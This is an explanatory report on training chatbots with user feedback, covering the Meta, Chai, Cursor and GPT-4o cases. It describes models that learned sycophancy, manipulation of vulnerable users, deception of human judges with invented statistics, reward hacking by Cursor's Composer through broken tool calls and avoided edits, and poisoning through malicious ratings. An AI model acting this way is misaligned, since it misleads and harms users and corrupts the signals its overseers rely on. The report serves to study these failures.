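Human judges approved of the trained models' answers more often, although the answers were hardly more accurate. In one of the reading experiments, the judges did worse than chance. The trained models were better at defending wrong answers with invented statistics or selective quotations. Their programs were harder to read, and incorrect ones often passed every test that the judges wrote.

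Careless judging is unlikely to explain this, because most of the judges did worse with the trained models, and the programming judges spent slightly longer on those models' programs. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the models became more accurate and their mistakes misled people far less often. The likely cause was therefore the imperfect reward rather than reinforcement learning itself.

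The programming reward correlated with the human judges' evaluations nearly as strongly as those evaluations correlated with one another (0.59, against 0.63). This is one answer to the objection that the reward seems designed to be exploited because a program needed to pass only two easy tests. Chatbot Arena's ratings are a stronger answer, because people had given them for other purposes.

Williams and colleagues regard these results as a conservative estimate of what would happen with real users. A model usually has no information about a paid judge, whereas a user reveals problems and opinions that the model can exploit. However, users know their own circumstances and may have days to find a mistake instead of three minutes. The experiment shows that training can make a model more misleading to people who are trying to find the truth. It didn't test whether a model would encourage a user's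 addiction if doing so earned a better rating.

### Competing for customers, voters and followers

Audiences can also reward a model for being more persuasive than a rival. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini then simulated 20 people with different life stories, each of whom chose one of the two.

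One method trained the models to imitate the winning messages, a form of success conditioning. The other also trained them to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o, another language model, then checked messages about new products, candidates and stories for harmful content. The table shows the share of messages in which it found harmful content.

| Harmful content | Model | Before training | Trained on winning messages | Trained on comments too |
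|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading product claims | Qwen | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| | Llama | 2.3% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Populist campaign rhetoric | Qwen | 26.7% | 30.0% | 29.9% |
| | Llama | 23.0% | 24.5% | 25.0% |
| Campaign disinformation | Qwen | 5.7% | 7.0% | 7.2% |
| | Llama | 5.1% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Posts encouraging harmful behaviour | Qwen | 1.6% | 1.7% | 1.9% |
| | Llama | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.4% |
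| Disinformation in posts | Qwen | 1.7% | 4.0% | 4.8% |
| | Llama | 7.8% | 6.6% | 5.5% |

Most of these figures rose even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. In one example, a pitch for a watch case described it as silicone, which the product description did not mention. In another, a post about a bombing gave the death toll as 80 when the news report gave it as at least 78.

The paper's headline numbers make the changes sound larger. It reports that a 7.5% boost in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. Disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts, and the trained model won about 57.5% of its contests with the original, where an even match would be 50%. Some other headline pairs combine results from different training runs. The 6.3% gain in sales comes from the Llama model trained only on winning messages, whose misleading claims rose by 5.7%. The 14.0%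 rise in deceptive marketing quoted alongside that gain comes from the model trained on comments too.

El and Zou also tested one of the trained Llama models on people, who preferred its sales pitches to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), so the simulated audience had predicted a real preference. But only about three more pitches per thousand contained misleading claims after training, too few to explain a gain of six percentage points. Most of the extra appeal must have come from something else, such as livelier writing. Qwen made over 50% more misleading claims after training on winning messages, but its sales pitches won almost no more contests than before. The experiment is therefore better evidence that such training can increase deception than that deception wins customers.

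The results also depended on how the researchers described the simulated audience. When they used age, education, income and similar facts instead of life stories, misleading product claims and populism still rose, by an average of 18% and 19% respectively in relative terms. Campaign disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

### Milder feedback and newer models

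In the therapy setting, some users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them to harm themselves or others. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) uses much milder feedback. The researchers continually update a model on feedback from simulated users, who include friendly learners who give only positive reactions and accept refusals without complaint. The paper argues that training a model on its own outputs can gradually make its behaviour worse, even when the training looks harmless. This would be a different route to harm from the one Williams and colleagues found, because these users don't reward harmful answers. The experiment doesn't resolve the doubts about simulated users.

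The results may also depend on model size. Williams and colleagues repeated their experiments with three of Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion weights, and harmful behaviour increased in all three. A larger model might be better at recognising vulnerable users, but it might also have had more thorough safety training, so these tests do not show how the most capable models would respond.

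Some evidence about newer models comes from *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which gave 15 models a hidden sales goal without further training. In one scenario, an airline passenger who is short of money asks a model whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without a goal, the model recommended the refund in all 20 trials. When told to promote the voucher, it used her lack of money as a reason to take it.

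Fourteen of the models pursued such goals, and 12 used a customer's distress or money problems to do so. Among the nine open models, the goal increased this kind of exploitation by 10.4 percentage points more when customers said money was tight than when they said it wasn't an issue. For anxious customers, the difference was 6.7 points. But the models exploited customers who said they knew little about the subject slightly less than those who said they knew a lot. GPT-6.1-sol pursued the goals in at most 2.1% of replies under any of the instructions.

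The experiment suggests that many models can already use a customer's troubles as a sales argument, and that training on feedback would only have to make them do it more often. It does not show that such training would produce this behaviour, because these models were following instructions.

Manipulation can work without lowering people's ratings. Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4o advisers with a hidden objective multiplied the odds that people chose a worse option by five to eight, yet participants still rated the advisers as helpful. They also cite research with 10,101 participants in which a model's tendency to manipulate did not reliably predict its success. Counting manipulative replies, as Williams and colleagues did, therefore gives only a rough idea of the harm. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures both the model's behaviour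 and its effects on people's beliefs and decisions about public policy, finance and health, using experiments in the United States, Britain and India.

### Users who find out

The simulated users never learned from experience, so they reacted to a false booking confirmation in the last round just as they had in the first. A real traveller would find out it was false when the hotel had no room for her. El and Zou similarly note that real users, unlike the simulated audience in their study, can draw on outside knowledge and penalise made-up information. If enough users did so in time to affect the ratings, training could favour honesty, as it would if the shop's customers learned to distrust its bot.

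Longer conversations would give users more time to notice manipulation, but also give the model more time to influence them. The main experiments by Williams and colleagues had only one or two replies per conversation. In exploratory tests with up to ten replies, training became unstable and the model did not become noticeably more harmful. The researchers expect better training methods to make manipulation more effective over longer conversations, but their results don't show this.

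They also accept that users would probably discover false booking confirmations eventually. The behaviour that appeared after filtering is harder to discover, because a user whom the chatbot talks out of a trip never arrives at the hotel and may never learn that the booking software failed.

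## Training on live reactions: Meta AI, Cursor and Chai

Several companies have published results from training models on real users' reactions. Their tests involve far more people than any laboratory experiment, but the companies chose what to measure and report.

### Hearts and farewells

Users of Meta AI, Meta's chatbot, can press and hold a reply to give it a Love reaction, a heart emoji. They do so for about 0.1% of replies. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* describes how Meta trained a reward model on a million replies, a tenth of them with hearts, to predict whether a reply would get one. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated closely (0.95) with the change in hearts in live tests. However, the reward model was poor at telling true answers from false ones.

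The researchers then trained three versions of a Llama model, changing only the weight on predicted hearts. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in all three. An A/B test sent each version at least a million prompts.

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million replies | about 1,000 | 1,097 (+9.7%) | 1,280 (+28%) |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
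| Unsafe answers in safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Farewells became more common because users often give a heart as they finish a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have a heart. The farewell probably did little to cause this, since a user who leaves satisfied may give a heart anyway. But the reward model had learned only that farewells and hearts go together, so it also gave high scores to farewells in the middle of a conversation. In one example, a user greets the chatbot and the high-scoring reply says how nice it was to chat. When another user typed gibberish, the version with the highest weight said goodbye repeatedly. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

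Farewells seem to explain only a small part of the extra hearts. At the highest weight, about 21,000 more replies per million contained "bye". If each of these replies was twice as likely as average to get a heart, they would account for about 21 of the 280 extra hearts. Other ways of saying goodbye would add some, but most of the gain probably came from the more cheerful tone the researchers noticed when they read the replies. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

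The smaller gain is less certain than it appears in the table. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.7% to 18.7%, and the true uncertainty is probably larger because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, while one enthusiastic user can give many hearts.

Meta reports helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%. These are percentages of a reward score, which are hard to interpret because the score's zero point is arbitrary. If the scores follow the usual formula for comparing two answers, a gap of 0.25 means people would prefer the original chatbot's answer about 56% of the time. Safety also got slightly worse. Users rarely give a heart to a refusal, even an appropriate one, and filtering the training data for this bias helped only marginally.

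The researchers limited the farewells by giving hearts less weight. At a weight of 0.1 they saw no repeated goodbyes, although "bye" was still almost three times as common as before. They suggest counting predicted hearts only when an answer also scores well for helpfulness. That might work better than adding the two rewards, because a very high score for warmth could no longer make up for an unhelpful answer.

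### Why more hearts may not mean more use

Meta chose hearts partly because they correlate with retention. Users whose share of hearts on their first day with the chatbot was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in their second week. The same difference in the share of thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in the share of thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. These figures adjust for how many prompts people sent on the first day and how often they generated images.

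They don't adjust for how much people liked the chatbot to begin with. People who enjoy it will give more hearts and are also more likely to come back, so persuading them to give another heart may not make them return more often. The correlation also concerns much larger differences in hearts than the A/B test produced. If the share of hearts means the share of replies that receive one, the test raised it by only 0.028 percentage points. Even if hearts directly caused people to stay, that increase would raise the odds of retention by about 0.02%.

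The paper gives no retention results for the three versions. A chatbot that says goodbye early and asks fewer questions could well get more hearts while people use it less.

### Conversation length and return visits at Chai

Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters, had already compared two signals by their effect on return visits. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, trained reward models to predict whether a user would keep writing after a reply and whether they would press a button to get a different one. The chatbot drafted four replies, and the app sent the one with the highest score. The chatbot's weights stayed the same, as in the BlenderBot experiment.

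The researchers gave separate groups of new users chatbots with different reward models for 30 days. The table shows the change relative to a chatbot without a reward model.

| The reward model favoured replies after which users would | Conversation length | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| Not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Do both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

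Choosing replies that kept people writing made conversations much longer, but choosing replies that people didn't reject raised retention about twice as much. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, a team that compared the two methods by conversation length would have chosen the one that raised retention less.

Avoiding bad replies may matter more than finding exciting ones. Chai also tried training on star ratings, 84% of which were the maximum of four. Training for at least three stars lengthened conversations by 9.8%, while training for four had no clear effect.

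The paper reads like an unfinished draft, with an "X" where some results should be. It also doesn't measure whether users were better off.

Meta's signal, heart reactions, favours a warm goodbye, whereas Chai's rewards replies that keep the user writing, so it counts the last reply before the user leaves as a failure. A reward like Chai's could favour the manipulative responses to goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps.

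### Engagement as the goal

Meta later set out to increase usage directly. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive models for the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta judged each launch by two measures over a week. "Breadth" is the average share of days on which people engaged with the product, and "depth" is the average amount of engagement among people who engaged at all. Depth can rise simply because casual users have stopped using the product, so it has to be read alongside breadth.

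Seven of the eight models launched after the public release raised both measures. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Paid annotators supplied the main reward by choosing the more engaging of two replies. Predictions of users' own reactions played a smaller part, and Nie and colleagues concluded that they were unsuitable as a direct reward for reinforcement learning. They give four reasons:

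- Users often ignore a clarifying question and give a thumbs-up to the answer that follows, so the reward model favours long answers over questions.
- Thumbs-up cluster at the end of conversations, where flattery is common. Nie and colleagues compare the result with the sycophancy that OpenAI found in ChatGPT.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model can score well by recognising the use instead of judging the reply.
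- A user who is already pleased may react well to whatever comes next, so the reward model pays too much attention to earlier messages.

They settled on using predicted thumbs-up and predicted continuation only to help rank candidate replies for supervised fine-tuning.

Model 12 was the exception among the eight launches. A reward model trained on user conversations scored its replies higher than the previous model's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%. A second reward model, trained on internal conversations, scored them higher only 43.7% of the time. In the live test, breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited the reward model's mistakes, and decided to keep such win rates below 65%.

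Changes in the conversations also made the reward models less accurate. One trained on annotators' choices up to September 2024 matched 72.5% of the choices in its latest batch, but only 57.2% of those made in October (chance is 50%). Adding the October choices to its training data restored the accuracy. A company that keeps changing its chatbot therefore has to keep collecting judgements, or it will train the chatbot on a reward that no longer reflects what people prefer.

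Old habits can also return through logged conversations, so correcting the reward that caused a habit may not remove it. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, so it could not reward emojis directly. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The researchers attribute this to the model copying the style of earlier messages in the logs.

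The published metrics cover engagement, safety, style and how well characters follow instructions. They don't include loneliness, dependence or any other outcome in users' lives, so even a successful launch is weak evidence that people benefited.

### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Coding tools have a better signal available, because a programmer who keeps a change has usually had some chance to test it. Cursor first trained on live reactions with Tab, a feature that predicts a programmer's next edit and lets her accept it with one key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one she rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If she accepts with probability p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

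0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model does best by staying silent when p is below 25%. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28% larger share of them. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, the total number of accepted suggestions hardly changed. The benefit was fewer interruptions.

Acceptance rates can also be misleading. GitHub says in *The road to better completions* that it originally optimised Copilot, a rival to Cursor, for the highest acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. It now also counts how many of the accepted characters stay in the code.

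Composer is Cursor's coding agent, a model that reads files, runs commands and edits code on a user's instructions. Jackson and colleagues describe a cycle in which Cursor collects billions of tokens (pieces of text) from users' sessions, turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts the model's weights, and runs tests to catch anything that has got worse. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version, and it can do this as often as every five hours. The speed lets Cursor train each version on that version's own output, which reduces the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. Fresh data also helped in one test at Meta, where training the AI characters on recent conversations instead of older ones raised depth by 10.6%.

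In A/B tests, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and response times fell by 10.3%. Cursor's post gives no sample sizes or margins of error. The faster responses might explain some of the drop in complaints. At Chai, adding a one-second delay without changing the replies shortened conversations by 3%.

Programmers may also have learned to ask Composer only for what it does well, as the shop's customers did with its bot. Random assignment doesn't rule this out. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that people's requests depend on a model's earlier responses, so two groups that have used different versions can start sending different requests.

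### Two ways Composer avoided bad rewards

Composer calls tools to read files and run commands, and sometimes a call is broken. Cursor originally left these cases out of the training data. Composer then learned to send broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

If success earns +1 and failure −1, and Composer has a 20% chance of completing a task, an honest attempt earns −0.6 on average. A broken call earns nothing because the example is dropped from the training data. Training therefore makes honest attempts at such tasks less likely each time they fail but never discourages broken calls, so broken calls make up a growing share of responses. Cursor fixed this by keeping them in the data as negative examples.

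In the other exploit, Composer asked clarifying questions to avoid writing risky code. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. Asking is sometimes right, but because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed, and Composer made fewer and fewer edits. Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the editing rate, although the post doesn't explain how.

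Tab's reward also gives zero for doing nothing, but Cursor had chosen the threshold at which doing nothing should score better than making a suggestion. Composer's reward had no such threshold. Meta's thumbs-up had the opposite fault and penalised useful questions. Neither Composer's reward nor Meta's scored a question by what happened after the user answered it.

### When users expose cheating

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training gives a model more to exploit, since any step from collecting data to calculating the reward can contain a mistake. But they argue that cheating is harder to get away with than in a simulated environment, where it just earns a higher score. Real users are trying to get something done and won't tolerate cheating, so each exploit helps reveal a flaw in the training setup.

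Meta's Model 12 is good evidence for this. The reward model trained on user conversations rated it highly, but people engaged with it less in the live test. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), about a video recommender, offers another argument in Cursor's favour, which is that training directly on users' reactions reduces reward hacking because there is no reward model to exploit. In its A/B tests, direct feedback raised watch time by 0.61%, compared with 0.54% for a reward model. But watch time is itself a proxy, so this result can't show whether the recommender had learned to exploit its viewers.

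Composer's exploits reveal a gap in the argument. A programmer would probably notice a failed command or an unnecessary question, yet training favoured both until engineers changed the reward. Users' annoyance can correct a model only if it reaches the training data and counts against the behaviour that caused it. Jackson and colleagues say that increasing the reward improves the model if the reward truly captures what users want. That condition is demanding, and it did not hold in these cases.

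The argument also depends on users being able to see the failure. If an edit stops a program from starting, the programmer finds out within minutes and removes it. But a program with a security hole runs normally, so the edit that caused it stays and counts in Composer's favour. Cursor usually gets its feedback within an hour of an edit, so a fault that appears next month is too late to be counted. The hidden booking failures in the experiments by Williams and colleagues are a more extreme case.

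*PushGen* (2025) describes a system that writes notifications to get people to watch videos. Clicks depend heavily on details such as a celebrity's name or a specific number, and the researchers found that reinforcement learning could amplify this preference until the notifications contained false claims. Users would discover that a celebrity wasn't in the video only after they had clicked. The team postponed reinforcement learning and instead used supervised fine-tuning, with a reward model to choose between drafts.

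Cursor expects its agents to work for hours before returning to the user, and says feedback will then be less frequent but clearer, because the user will judge a complete result. This should help with failures that show up in the result, such as a feature that doesn't work. It may make other failures harder to spot, since someone who receives hours of work at once is less likely to read every line.

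### Users who steer the signal

Cursor's argument assumes that users want the product to work, but some people have other aims. Microsoft discovered this in March 2016 with Tay, a Twitter chatbot meant to learn from the people who talked to it (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*). Peter Lee, the company's head of research, wrote in a post quoted by Neowin that Microsoft had expected more interaction to make Tay "better and better". But Tay was soon denying the Holocaust, and Microsoft deactivated it within 24 hours (BBC, *Tay*). By then it had posted more than 96,000 tweets (Wikipedia, *Tay (chatbot)*).

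Lee blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who exploited a vulnerability. He didn't say what the vulnerability was, so it is unclear how much of the abuse Tay had learned and how much it was only repeating. Microsoft had tested Tay with many groups of users beforehand, but people who join a study usually have no reason to sabotage it.

Today's chatbots mostly learn between releases, when millions of sincere ratings may outnumber a few malicious ones. *LLM Hypnosis* tested whether a malicious minority could still change a model, using small open models and simulated attackers who could only write prompts and rate the replies. When 200 of 2,000 training examples were malicious, the model chose a planted falsehood about an invented animal in up to 65% of multiple-choice questions, compared with 5% before. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a routine check would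 probably have missed the problem.

Adding sincere ratings weakened the attack surprisingly little. In the case of false financial news, training on 100 malicious examples mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones raised the rate at which the model chose the falsehood from 34% to 73%. The researchers suggest that ordinary ratings mostly concern other subjects, so they do little to counteract malicious ratings that consistently favor one claim. If they are right, having many users protects a model less than one might expect.

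The model rarely repeated planted facts when it answered in its own words, doing so in only 16% of answers even when 5,000 of the 10,000 examples were malicious. The researchers also didn't test a live product, where a company may filter ratings or limit how much any one account can contribute. Meta left hostile reactions in its data on hearts and relied on the separate safety reward to counteract them. That may help with dangerous answers but would do little about a falsehood that looks harmless.

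Insecure code was much easier to plant. When 200 of the 2,000 examples were malicious, the model wrote code that skipped a security check in 60% of its open-ended answers. The researchers think this is because the model could already write such code, and training only had to make it do so more often. Sincere users might not correct this, since the code does what they asked for.

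## How launch tests select a model: GPT-4o and Llama 4

When a developer tests several finished models on users and releases the highest scorer, users' biases affect the choice even if no model is trained on their reactions. If users overrate flattery, the most flattering model has an advantage, even if its developers didn't intend it to flatter. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that had scored highest in such a test, then withdrew it within days. The same month, Meta was criticized for entering a special version of Llama 4 in a public voting contest.

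### Why the winner looks better than it is

Suppose the shop tests ten new bots on 10,000 customers each, and all ten have the same true containment rate of 60%. Chance typically moves each measured rate up or down by about half a percentage point (one standard deviation). The highest of ten such measurements is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the true value, so the winner should show about 60.8%. Once every customer has the winning bot, the rate falls back to 60%. Each test was fair, but keeping only the best result overstates the rate. The overstatement grows with the number of candidates, from 0.56 standard deviations with two to 2.25 with fifty.

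Real candidates also differ from one another, so a candidate's score has three parts:

score = real help + empty appeal + luck.

Empty appeal is anything that raises the score without helping the customer, such as confident reassurance about a lost parcel. Suppose real help, empty appeal and luck vary independently across candidates, with standard deviations of 1, 2 and 0.5 points. On average, the highest scorer of ten candidates then beats the average candidate by about 3.53 points, of which 0.67 are real help, 2.69 are empty appeal and 0.17 are luck. Retesting the winner on new customers removes the luck but not the empty appeal, because the new customers like it just as much.

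The winner can even be less helpful than the average candidate. If the scores follow a bell curve, its expected lead in real help is

m × Cov(s,v) / sd(s),

where s is the score, v is real help and m is 1.54 for ten candidates. The sign depends on the same covariance that decides whether training on successful interactions does good or harm. In this example, it turns negative if the correlation between empty appeal and real help is below −0.5.

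### The April 2025 update, day by day

OpenAI gave its account in a short statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and in a longer post-mortem on 2 May. A New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, adds details from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Some spoke with OpenAI's approval and others anonymously.

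| Date in 2025 | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Late March | OpenAI releases the version it calls GG internally | Hill and Valentino-DeVries |
| April | In A/B tests, users prefer a candidate called HH and are more likely to return to it daily | Four unnamed employees |
| Before launch | The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone finds that HH feels off | An unnamed team member; OpenAI confirms that some testers felt this |
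| 24–25 April | OpenAI releases the update to all users | OpenAI |
| 27 April | Late on Sunday, OpenAI edits the system prompt to reduce the flattery | OpenAI |
| 28 April | OpenAI begins a full rollback, which takes about 24 hours | OpenAI |

In the year after GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. Each combined many small training changes that engineers had tested separately. The April update included changes to user feedback, memory and data freshness, one of which added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

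An invented example shows how changes that look harmless separately can do this. Suppose the primary reward scores an honest answer 1 point higher than a flattering one, and two new changes each raise the flattering answer's score by 0.6 points. The honest answer still wins by 0.4 points with either change alone, but the flattering answer wins by 0.2 with both. An engineer who tested the changes one at a time would miss this reversal.

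According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers built many candidates and narrowed them down to the handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety. One of these, HH, then stood out in the A/B tests. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. Fortune pointed out during the rollback that OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, included a rule against flattering users. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, so a model that was too nice to ordinary users could pass them all.

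The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, so in its account managers overrode a vague unease. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy, which suggests that some colleagues had already identified the problem. Both accounts could be true if that discussion never reached the formal review. OpenAI accepts that launching was "the wrong call" and that it gave too much weight to test users' positive reactions.

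### Why the public disagreed with the test

Complaints began at once. ChatGPT told one user, who was mocking it, that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential as a business. When a reporter at Fortune (2025) asked for feedback on an outline, ChatGPT called the material "a game-changer". She enjoyed the praise until she wondered whether ChatGPT would ever tell her an idea was second-rate.

OpenAI has not explained why people in the A/B tests liked a model that drew so many complaints, beyond saying that the tests lacked the right signals. Most users may have liked it. An A/B test compares averages, so a small group with a strong dislike hardly affects the result, whereas complaints come mainly from people with strong feelings. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so if one in a thousand complained, that would be half a million people. Publicity may also have changed how people saw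 the answers. Someone in a test sees only the praise for her own idea and may believe it, but she has a reason to doubt it after seeing the chatbot praise an idea for a soggy cereal café.

In its first statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. But if the four employees are right about daily returns, a longer-term signal had favoured HH too. The company still regards return visits as evidence of usefulness. Catching HH through return visits would have required a test long enough for users to tire of the flattery, and some might never have tired of it.

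### The version that OpenAI restored

OpenAI went back to GG, an earlier version that it described as having "more balanced" behaviour. But Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

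HH was therefore the default for only a few days and is unlikely to explain most of the harm people have linked to GPT-4o. Altman and other leaders had received strange emails in March from people who said ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. Allan Brooks's three weeks of conversations took place in May, after the rollback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. These cases don't establish that the chatbot caused the crises, and they are even weaker evidence about which version was responsible.

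GPT-4o's training on user preferences may also go back well before April. In the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) cite people who worked on the original May 2024 model and say OpenAI trained it on comparisons that ChatGPT showed to users millions of times a day. The company called this method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". In internal tests, early versions trained heavily this way were not much better at science or reasoning, but they did far better than expected on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), where visitors vote between two unnamed models. One person told Schechner and colleagues that the method gave daily use "a 'wow' bump". Engineers kept using it for later updates, although some staff had warned that too much of it could make the model unsafe.

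All of this comes from unnamed sources. If they are right, HH and GG were both trained on user reactions, HH more than GG, so comparing them would understate how much such training had changed GPT-4o since its launch.

### Several changes at once

The GPT-4o case does not show how much the thumbs-up reward contributed to the model's sycophancy. OpenAI's "early assessment" is that each of several changes may have played a part, while the New York Times reported that OpenAI's teams had identified the cause as too much weight on exchanges that users had liked. Neither account includes the experiment needed to settle this, in which OpenAI would train and compare eight versions of the model, one for each combination of the three changes it named. Meta's test with hearts is better evidence that such a reward changes a model's behaviour, because only the weight on predicted hearts varied, but it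 did not measure sycophancy.

It is also unclear whether training or selection contributed more to the model's sycophancy. If all the finalists were about equally sycophantic, the A/B tests did little harm, since any winner would have flattered people. If HH was much more sycophantic than the others, the tests favored the worst candidate. OpenAI has not published results for the candidates it rejected or the size of HH's lead.

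### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025. OpenAI described it as "less effusively agreeable", and psychiatrists at Stanford who tested it with the charity Common Sense Media found it better at detecting mental health problems. Many users found GPT-5 cold. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that OpenAI decided within 24 hours to bring GPT-4o back because paying customers asked for it. In a question-and-answer session on Reddit, one user told Altman to take the strong bonds people had formed with GPT-4o "as a measure of success".

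The loudest complaints in April were about too much warmth, and in August about too little. They probably came from different people, and no single default could have satisfied both groups, as OpenAI had already said in April. It later let users choose between personalities such as "friendly" and "candid". People who dislike flattery can use this to avoid it, but those most drawn to validation can choose more of it, so an individual's choice can introduce the same bias as an A/B test.

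It is hard to tell from users' attachment to a model whether the model benefits them. Someone who had built a working routine around GPT-4o and someone who could not bear to lose it would have sent OpenAI much the same request to keep the model. #keep4o, a campaign by GPT-4o's users, says that people relied on the model for professional, creative and clinical stability, and rejects the claim that it was excessively flattering. OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

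The company also had commercial reasons to give these users what they wanted. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". According to four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack, he wrote that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Goldman (2025) reported that in December Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google. In his memo, quoted by Schechner and colleagues, Altman called for "better use of user signals" and said that OpenAI should, for example, be at the top of LMArena.

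OpenAI says that it had meanwhile adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence, and that it balances feedback with expert review and safety testing. The memo is consistent with this, since better use of a signal could mean filtering it more carefully. But LMArena is a poor check on flattery, because its voters also choose the answer they prefer. The pressure to grow continued into 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) says that ChatGPT missed a target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, citing a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources.

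OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) explained that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, and that feedback from its supporters had shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The 0.1% figure understates demand, because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying subscribers, while most people use ChatGPT free. Some users responded to the news by building their own versions (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*).

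User reactions have continued to influence OpenAI's models since then. OpenAI wrote in its release notes that GPT-5.3 Instant "directly reflects user feedback" on tone, relevance and conversational flow, but did not say whether it used the feedback as a reward in training. For GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May 2026, OpenAI reported 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims in difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). Testing on flagged conversations misses errors that no user noticed, but it is safer than using the flags as a reward because users only have to point out where an answer went wrong, and OpenAI can check the facts separately.

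### Llama 4 on LMArena

LMArena converts its visitors' votes into scores with the same kind of formula that reward models use. A model that scores 100 points higher than another should win about 64% of their matchups.

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, a version of its Maverick model scored well enough on LMArena to look like a serious challenger to the best closed models. The Verge reported that Meta had disclosed in the fine print that this was an "experimental chat version" optimised for "conversationality", which was different from the model people could download. LMArena then published more than 2,000 of its contests, in which the experimental version gave longer and more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder (2025). The site also tested the public version, which performed worse than several older models, including GPT-4o.

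Meta replied that it often experiments with different variants (AiNews). LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that the model was "customized" to optimise for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). It also changed its rules. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that Llama 4's results "were fudged a little bit", because the team had used different models for different benchmarks (reported by The Decoder).

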